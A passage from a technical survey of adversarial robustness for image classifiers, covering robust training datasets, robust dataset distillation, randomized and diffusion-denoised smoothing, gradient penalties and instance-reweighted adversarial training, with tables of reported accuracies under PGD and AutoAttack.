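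Much of the original network's robustness did not carry over. At a budget of 0.25, accuracy was 77.3% on the robust training images, 62.5% on images made the same way from the test set, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Part of the loss therefore comes from overfitting, and part from the difference between the constructed images and real photographs.

The method is circular as a replacement for adversarial training, because step 1 is adversarial training. Later users could train on the dataset without running attacks themselves, but at a budget of 0.5 they would get less than a third of the accuracy of the network used to make it. Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset to test their explanation of adversarial examples, and the circularity doesn't undermine that test.

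### Optimising the training set directly

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to compute a robust dataset without a robust network to copy. The obstacle is that the effect of changing a training image appears only after a full training run. They avoided this with kernel regression, where a single formula gives the trained predictor:

$$
\hat f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y
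$$

X contains the training images, Y their labels, and K measures the similarity between images. Tsilivis and colleagues used neural tangent kernels. With these kernels, the formula describes an infinitely wide network at the end of training. Their algorithm, adv-KIP, draws a batch of real images, attacks them with PGD against the current predictor, and then adjusts X and Y by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It repeats this for up to a few hundred rounds. The method still uses attacks, but to build the dataset rather than to train the network.

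Ordinary networks trained on the finished datasets looked extremely robust at first. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the largest pixel change, a small convolutional network kept 97.2% accuracy under PGD, against 95.8% with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0%, against 88.8%. The CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, follow a similar pattern for two of the three networks below:

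| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, optimised dataset | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Small CNN, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| VGG11, optimised dataset | 74.9% | 53.2% | 0.3% |
| VGG11, adversarial training | 69.7% | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| ResNet20, optimised dataset | 81.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet20, adversarial training | 74.0% | 39.2% | 35.4% |

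The cause was gradient masking. The networks trained on optimised data were so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanished around correctly classified images. The results of the individual attacks in AutoAttack confirm this. The attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient left the small CNN with 66.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack whose loss is unaffected by multiplying all the logits by the same factor reduced accuracy to 0%, and a random search that needs no gradients reduced it to 0.03%. Overconfidence protected these image classifiers much as lowering the temperature protected the text classifiers that Raina and colleagues attacked, but here the overconfidence came from the training data alone.

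A little robustness remained at smaller perturbation budgets. At 4/255, VGG11 kept 6.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the small CNN kept 0.02%. For comparison, a classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10% under any attack.

### Retesting the robust dataset

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained four architectures on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.2% to 6.9% with a Euclidean budget of about 0.5, and from 7.2% to 26.3% with half that budget. These accuracies are much lower than the original ones, even though Ilyas and colleagues had already tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second loss function.

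Some of the difference comes from how the networks were trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that Tsilivis's group used no data augmentation, the small random changes to training images that are standard for CIFAR-10. In Li and Wang's experiments, a network trained on a robust dataset kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas's group measured with PGD. They also found that the choice of augmentation can greatly change the results.

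The robust dataset appears to give some real robustness, but it is modest and fragile. In the same experiments, robustness almost disappeared when the networks first learned from the robust images without labels. Of the four ways of learning compared, the worst gave an accuracy of 0.2% at a budget of 4/255.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 and measured how quickly the benefit fades. They used a 100-step PGD attack that aims for a chosen wrong label, so true robustness may be lower:

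| Budget on the largest pixel change | Ordinary training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 2.0% | 61.6% |

To find out why the two networks differ so much, they also checked how strongly each successful attack changed the outputs of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that works on all of them probably exploits a pattern in the data, while one that barely affects the others exploits a quirk of a single network. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robust data barely affected the others. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, even though its training images were designed to exclude them.

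Their explanation is that robust features are built from many non-robust ones, so a network can fit the robust images without combining those non-robust features in a robust way. If they are right, better images of the same kind may not close the gap, because the dataset does not determine which features a network learns.

### Robust dataset distillation

Later researchers combined the search for robust data with dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images. Robust distillation aims to require only ordinary training from the user, unlike methods that add generated images to adversarial training.

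Most of these methods still run attacks while they build the dataset. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) treats the task as three nested problems: choosing the data, training a network on them and attacking that network. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) records how a network's parameters change during adversarial training, then looks for synthetic images that make the parameters change in a similar way during ordinary training.

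In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid full adversarial training by penalising the curvature of the loss while creating the distilled images. They report higher accuracy and robustness than adversarial training in the same setting, with much less computation.

Compressing the training set may by itself improve robustness slightly. *DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark of distilled datasets, found that they generally produce more robust networks than the full datasets do, and that smaller distilled sets often do better than larger ones. But when Tsilivis and colleagues tested ordinary distilled sets at standard perturbation budgets, kernel predictors had 0% accuracy under a one-step attack on MNIST and at most 2.5% on CIFAR-10. The advantage may therefore be confined to small perturbations.

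Recent AutoAttack results also become weak as the budget grows. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, introduced C2R, which attacks images during distillation and gives priority to those that come closest to being misclassified. They compared it with ROME, an earlier robust method, and D4M, which generates typical images of each class without aiming for robustness. These are results for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10:

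| Method and images per class | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4M, 1 | 23.4% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| ROME, 1 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| C2R, 1 | 35.0% | 24.1% | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| D4M, 50 | 69.8% | 43.0% | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| ROME, 50 | 60.2% | 38.7% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| C2R, 50 | 64.7% | 40.7% | 22.5% | 3.6% |

With one image per class, the robust methods clearly beat D4M. With 50, C2R beat D4M by less than one percentage point at 2/255 and did worse than it at 1/255, so attacking during distillation gained very little over a method that ignores robustness. At 8/255, one of the other attacks reduced C2R's accuracy with 50 images per class to 0.1%. The small CNN of Tsilivis and colleagues, adversarially trained on the full dataset, reached 26.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

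The comparison puts distillation at a disadvantage because it uses only 500 images instead of 50,000. But the robust datasets of nearly full size also failed at 8/255, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain distillation's failure.

### How the input distribution affects adversarial training

The training distribution also affects robustness under adversarial training. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues altered whole datasets without changing the meaning of the images, then trained and tested networks on the altered versions. For CIFAR-10, they increased the saturation, which pushes pixel values towards the two extremes, and kept the PGD training procedure and the budget of 8/255 unchanged.

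On the original images, adversarial training reached 43.2% accuracy under PGD. At a saturation level of 16, it reached 79.7%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing the saturation below that of the original images lowered accuracy under attack to 33.0% and left clean accuracy almost the same. With ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed nearly constant up to level 16.

Smoothing MNIST digits replaces their nearly black-and-white pixels with shades of grey. This had the opposite effect to saturating photographs, and adversarially trained networks became much less robust as the smoothing increased. Even changing the exposure of CIFAR-10 images, by raising each pixel value to a fixed power, noticeably changed how robust adversarial training made the networks.

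A likely reason is that the budget stays fixed while the differences between images grow or shrink. A change of 8/255 covers much of the gap between two similar shades of grey, but only about 3% of the gap between black and white.

Saturation is not a defence for ordinary photographs, however. Ding and colleagues treat the saturated images as a new dataset, and the attacker perturbs them after saturation. If a deployed system saturated incoming photographs itself, the attacker could perturb them first, and the saturation might then enlarge the perturbation as well. The experiments do give a reason for caution when comparing training methods, because accuracy under attack depends partly on the dataset's contrast and exposure. A method that does well on one collection of images may do much worse on another with the same content.

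## Gaining robustness without adversarial examples: noise, smoothing and gradient penalties

The robust training sets in the previous section either were built using attacks or failed under strong ones. Two techniques that use no attacks during training have better evidence behind them. One adds random noise to each input and takes a vote over the model's predictions, and the other penalises the slope of the loss around each training input.

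The two techniques have different kinds of evidence behind them. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on true robustness, while accuracy under attack, or measured robustness, is an upper bound. If a model has a certified accuracy of 50% and an accuracy under attack of 60%, its true robustness is between the two.

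### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a second one from it. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label:

$$
g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)
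$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

The vote is useful only if f can classify noisy images correctly. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 194. A training set of clean photographs contains nothing like the result. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f in the ordinary way on images with the same kind of random noise added, without searching for damaging perturbations.

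### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

Suppose there are two classes and f correctly labels a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who shifts x by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The majority vote stays correct as long as f correctly labels more than half of the shifted copies.

We know p but not where f makes its mistakes, so we assume the worst arrangement. The density of the shifted cloud relative to the original is highest at the points furthest in the direction of δ. For a given share of mistakes before the shift, placing them there makes the share after it as large as possible. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

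This classifier's output depends only on the position along δ. A share p of the original cloud lies on the correct side, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The vote changes only when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, so a shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change it.

With more than two classes, let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

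$$
R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)
$$

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Changing the image by a Euclidean distance of less than 0.64 cannot alter the label. If f gave the top label to 99% of the copies and the runner-up to 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because in the linear worst case the smoothed classifier's prediction changes just beyond R. The proof holds for any architecture of f and any training method.

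Noise also removes the obstacle that stopped reweighting from bounding the adversarial loss, which is that the training data give perturbed inputs no weight. Gaussian noise gives every point around x some probability, so the noisy copies of x + δ follow the same distribution as those of x with different weights. The weight at a point z changes by a factor of

$$
\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)
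$$

and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two clouds is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), or about 0.82 in the example with a radius of 0.64. A worst case over weights can therefore cover an attack, provided that the weights apply to noisy copies of an input and the classifier decides by vote.

### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier g, not to the base classifier f run once on an image. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained on uniform random noise and used without a vote had accuracies below 1% under attack, compared with 24% to 28% for PGD training.

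Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier gave no prediction 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this by pushing images towards a tied vote.

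The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can therefore have a certified radius of 1. Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the image. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. For scale, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 steps each.

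These certificates do not require attacks during training, but such attacks help. SmoothAdv, introduced later in 2019, trains the base classifier on adversarial examples made to fool the smoothed classifier. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3.

### An ordinary classifier behind a denoiser

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids training on noise by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so that the classifier receives approximately clean images. The theorem allows any base classifier, so it also covers the denoiser and classifier combined. The early denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

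Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Such models learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise of many different strengths, so they already do what smoothing requires. The procedure is:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step t whose noise level matches, from σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, where α_t is the model's setting for how much of the original image remains at step t. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t to put it on the scale the model expects.
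3. Ask the diffusion model for its estimate of the clean image, in a single pass.
4. Classify that estimate with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and take the vote.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a public diffusion model and a public classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, without training either further. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At a radius of 3 it was 13.1%, about 10 points below the best. They say their method is ahead up to a radius of 2, although in their own table an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.

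The weakness at large radii comes from the denoiser. When the noise hides most of the image, the diffusion model fills in plausible details that may belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues also denoise in one pass for this reason, because the usual procedure of many small random steps produces sharper images with more invented content.

Training a denoiser on many noise strengths helped even when only one was used. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images denoised by a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many strengths, compared with 60.1% on images denoised by a model trained at that strength alone.

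The drawback is computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card. If that is the time for one noisy copy, the 10,000 copies used for each ImageNet certificate take about four hours. The smaller CIFAR-10 models process 825 copies a second, so 100,000 copies take two minutes.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

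The denoised images still differ from the clean ones that the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, compared two ways of fine-tuning the classifier to cope. One uses images denoised after random noise. The other first adjusts the noise by a gradient step to make the denoised image as hard to classify as possible, which brings back an inner maximisation, though over the noise. The table adds the results of Cohen and Carlini:

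| Method | Search during training | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | None | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | None | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuned, random noise | None | 100 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned, worst-case noise | Over the noise | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

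Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the state of the art, but they tested on only 100 images. Most of the progress since 2019 did not require a search, and at these radii worst-case noise beats random noise by one to seven percentage points, or one to seven images.

To reduce the computation the vote requires, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network by a linear function near each input and calculates how the noise passes through it. It takes almost a tenth of the time that standard smoothing does and certifies more images. Using one noise level for all inputs forces designers to trade accuracy at small radii against coverage at large ones, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs.

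Bounding how fast a network's output can change also gives a certificate, without noise or voting. If a two-class network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance and its output at x is 0.7, no perturbation shorter than 0.7/K can bring the output to zero and change the label. The certificate takes one pass through the network and holds with certainty, but it is hard to keep K small without severely limiting the network.

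In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network from operations that never increase distances. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1, which shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. It scales to between one and two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier networks of this type.

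### Penalising the input gradient

The most direct challenge to adversarial training comes from the gradient penalty, which approximates the adversarial loss for small budgets. Most earlier experiments found it far inferior to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried it on a modern network. They trained Swin-B, an image transformer, on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with the objective

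$$
0.8\,L(\theta,x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{0.225}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255}
$$

The subscript 1 denotes the L1 norm, which is dual to the L∞ norm that limits the largest pixel change. Dividing the budget by 0.225 converts it to the scale of the rescaled pixel values the network receives. The penalty's weight relative to the loss is 1.5 times its weight in the small-radius expansion.

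All the evidence here is measured, not certified. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, next to that of a network trained with three-step PGD at 4/255:

| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Although it was trained without perturbed images, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at the full budget. The gap between the two networks widens with the budget, as one would expect from a linear approximation. The comparison may overstate the penalty's relative performance at the smaller budgets, where adversarial training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better.

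Two results suggest that the penalty did not produce gradient masking. First, the accuracies above come from AutoAttack, which exposed the masking in the networks of Tsilivis and colleagues. Second, under a 100-step PGD attack, the penalised network's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, whereas a masked network often appears accurate at budgets that no classifier could withstand. The penalised network's accuracy also stayed within 10 percentage points of the adversarially trained network's up to a budget of 32/255.

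Training with the penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, 63% as long as adversarial training (2.94 seconds) and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training (0.75 seconds). The penalty requires five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for three-step PGD.

### Why earlier gradient penalties failed

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the earlier failures to the activation function. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape without the kink. They took one pre-trained ResNet-50, swapped its activations, fine-tuned each version briefly and then trained it both ways. AutoAttack used a budget of 4/255:

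| Activation | Clean, gradient penalty | Under AutoAttack, gradient penalty | Clean, adversarial training | Under AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations barely affected adversarial training but made the gradient penalty work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that gradient descent on the penalty uses the derivative of the network's gradient, and this derivative doesn't exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, so descent may fail to lower the penalty. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

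Robustness does not depend only on the size of the gradient. In a further experiment, they trained a Swin-B to concentrate the gradient of its class score on the edges of objects in the image, with no penalty on the gradient's size. This network had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, again without training on perturbed images.

### Data augmentation combined with DRO

Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, claim better robustness to both adversarial attacks and ordinary image damage such as blur and noise. Their method first varies the training images with one of three standard augmentation schemes. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, AugMix combines several alterations of one image, and NoisyMix also adds noise and blending. The method then minimises the loss on the augmented images plus a gradient penalty, which together approximate the worst-case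 loss over a Wasserstein ball.

The penalty brought modest gains on corrupted images, raising average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by about 1.1 percentage points across 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The gain was typically 2 to 5 points for seven types of corruption, mostly noise and blur.

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis ran only a 20-step PGD attack, and only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They did not use AutoAttack or attack the CIFAR networks. Accuracy under PGD, without the penalty before the arrow and with it after, was:

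| Augmentation | MNIST, 4/255 | MNIST, 16/255 | Fashion-MNIST, 4/255 | Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 34.9% → 42.5% | 23.0% → 28.1% | 27.0% → 33.1% | 9.8% → 12.1% |
| AugMix | 55.6% → 62.2% | 46.0% → 51.9% | 31.1% → 38.9% | 17.5% → 20.8% |
| NoisyMix | 73.8% → 81.7% | 70.9% → 79.3% | 32.5% → 38.0% | 23.2% → 27.0% |

The MNIST figures look odd. With no augmentation or penalty, accuracy was 9.74% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The standard test set has 974 eights among its 10,000 images, so this network may have labelled every attacked image as an eight. A change of 4/255 should be too small to do this to nearly black-and-white digits. With NoisyMix, quadrupling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by only about three points, although networks usually label over 99% of clean digits correctly. Something other than the size of the perturbation seems to cause many of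 the errors, which makes the gains hard to interpret.

Even if the results are taken at face value, the networks are not very robust. The small adversarially trained network of Tsilivis and colleagues did better on MNIST, scoring 88.8% against a stronger attack and a perturbation budget almost five times as large as 16/255.

Augmentation also contributed more than DRO did. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.2%, and augmented images alone raised it to 30.5%. One possible reason is the activation function, since the experiments used a ResNet with ReLUs, the kind of network on which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not make a strong penalty work.

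The accompanying theorem bounds the gap between the trained network's worst-case loss and the best achievable. It applies only loosely to these experiments because it assumes a squared ReLU, which has no kink, and measures perturbations by Euclidean length, whereas the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel.

### Comparison with the best adversarially trained networks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, the standard leaderboard for measured robustness. It changes slowly. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks on it, none newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a 2024 network in first place.

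The gap is smallest for the gradient penalty on ImageNet, where the leaderboard includes networks with the same architecture and budget. Both columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Architecture | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 51.56% | 56.16% | 4.6 points |
| Swin-L (larger) | 53.82% | 59.56% | 5.7 points |

The best network of any kind at this budget scores 59.68%. The penalised networks have clean accuracy 1.6 and 0.4 points higher than their adversarially trained counterparts, so part of the gap in robustness may reflect a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues increased the penalty weight on Swin-B, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about one point and clean accuracy fell by about one and a half.

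Comparisons across different test samples are less reliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the same adversarially trained Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 photographs, almost three points above its leaderboard score.

The RobustBench leaderboard does not treat smoothed classifiers in the same way as deterministic ones. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness, because these often hinder gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, but RobustBench concentrates on measured robustness, so comparing a smoothed classifier with the leaderboard's entries means comparing certified robustness with measured robustness.

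On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the best adversarially trained network has a measured accuracy of 84.97% under attack. Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% accuracy after fine-tuning their classifier on randomly noised and denoised images, or 63.8% with models trained only on CIFAR-10. The gap of about 19 points overstates the difference in true robustness by an unknown amount, because the smoothed classifier may resist attacks on images where its robustness can't be certified, and a stronger attack might lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy.

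Gaussian smoothing certifies very little when the budget limits the largest pixel change. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Carlini's certified accuracy is already down to 36.4% at a radius of 1, while the best adversarially trained network is 73.71% accurate at 8/255 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 corresponds to a distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table of certified results. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, an ImageNet certificate of radius 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one step on the 255-step scale.

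Diffusion models can also help without a vote. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes small classifiers trained on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model. These classifiers gain some measured robustness with little training compute and without full adversarial training, but the best adversarially trained networks are still more accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

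## Combining a changed distribution with adversarial perturbations

The networks with the highest accuracy under attack are all trained on perturbed inputs. This training can also change the distribution, either by giving some perturbed samples more weight than others or by adding new samples and perturbing those too. Reweighting has brought small gains, some of which disappeared under stronger attacks. Adding generated data has brought much larger gains.

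### Weights based on distance to the boundary

Adversarial training gives every perturbed sample equal weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that this wastes a network's capacity. Networks that easily fit the clean CIFAR-10 images could hardly reach zero error on perturbed ones in 100 passes through the data. As training went on, more images became hard to attack, yet they still made up most of the training signal. Their method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

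Measuring that distance exactly is impractical in a deep network, so GAIRAT counts how many steps of PGD, out of a maximum K, the image survives before the network mislabels it. If that count is κ, the weight is

$$
\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)
$$

where λ shifts the curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that falls after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, and one that falls after seven gets 0.02. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1.

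DRO would set the sample weights from the losses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues avoid this because a network trained on loss-maximising inputs learns to keep its loss on them low, so the losses no longer separate important samples from unimportant ones.

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. These results are for the best version saved during training. For the final version, accuracy under attack rose from 46.73% to 53.76%.

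### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed one detail of the attack by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before the softmax while searching for perturbations, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.1. The table compares their results with the original ones for the final networks. The longer attack restarts a 40-step search five times.

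| Training | 20-step PGD | With scaled logits | Longer PGD | With scaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling weakened the attack on the ordinary adversarially trained network and strengthened it on GAIRAT. A real attacker would use whichever version works best on each network, so the fair comparison is 46.08% for the ordinary network against 43.27% for GAIRAT. This puts GAIRAT almost three points behind instead of seven points ahead.

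Hitaj and colleagues diagnose gradient masking in GAIRAT, and note that taking more PGD steps did not reveal it. Low confidence is a likely cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards all nine wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities. If those probabilities are similar, the combined direction doesn't clearly favour any one label, whereas scaling up the logits turns it towards the most likely wrong label. GAIRAT gives well-protected images almost no weight, so its training does little to push their logits apart. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that GAIRAT does less well against some attacks other than PGD.

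### Weights based on confidence

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, weight each perturbed sample by e^(−αm), where m is the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong label, and α controls how uneven the weights are. With α = 2, a sample gets a weight of 0.37 if the correct label has probability 0.7 and the likeliest wrong label 0.2. If those probabilities are reversed, the weight is 2.72. Zeng and colleagues call the weights learnable because they change with the network's parameters, although the designer fixes α. They also choose the perturbations to maximise the weighted loss.

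They consider an attacker who can choose which images to attack. A sensible attacker would concentrate on the vulnerable ones, but averaging accuracy over all test images assumes that the attacker tries each one equally often. They therefore also report an accuracy that counts each perturbed test image in proportion to its weight. On CIFAR-10 with α = 2, a TRADES network scored 53.38% on the usual measure and 19.78% on the weighted one, while a network trained with their weights scored 54.10% and 23.62%. The gain on the weighted measure is less surprising because the test uses the same weight formula as the training.

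### Worst-case weights for perturbed samples

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, replace such hand-made rules with Kullback-Leibler DRO. They apply the exponential weights derived earlier to the losses on perturbed images. Substituting those weights into the objective gives

$$
\min_\theta\ r\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\,\ell_i^{\text{adv}}/r}\Big)
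$$

where ℓᵢ^adv is the loss on perturbed sample i and r is the temperature. A high temperature brings back ordinary adversarial training. For two samples with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 and r = 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the objective is 1.93 instead of the average of 1.5.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The middle column covers the three classes that each network defends worst:

| Training | 20-step PGD | PGD, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
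|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| Zeng's weights | 49.53% | 31.24% | 40.9% |
| Kullback-Leibler weights | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |

Kullback-Leibler weights raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points under PGD and by 0.4 under AutoAttack. Two variants of the method, which search for perturbations differently, scored 44.41% and 44.20% under AutoAttack, slightly below ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best variant raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.27% to 49.13%, but the method made no improvement on traffic signs.

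Worst-case weights should help the weakest classes most, and those classes need the help. Sow and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an average accuracy under attack of 49%, but only 14% on its weakest class. But they measured the gain on the weakest classes only with PGD, which greatly overstated the average gain and may overstate this gain too.

### Sets that both move and reweight mass

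Reweighting perturbed samples can also follow from a single ambiguity set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define one in two steps:

$$
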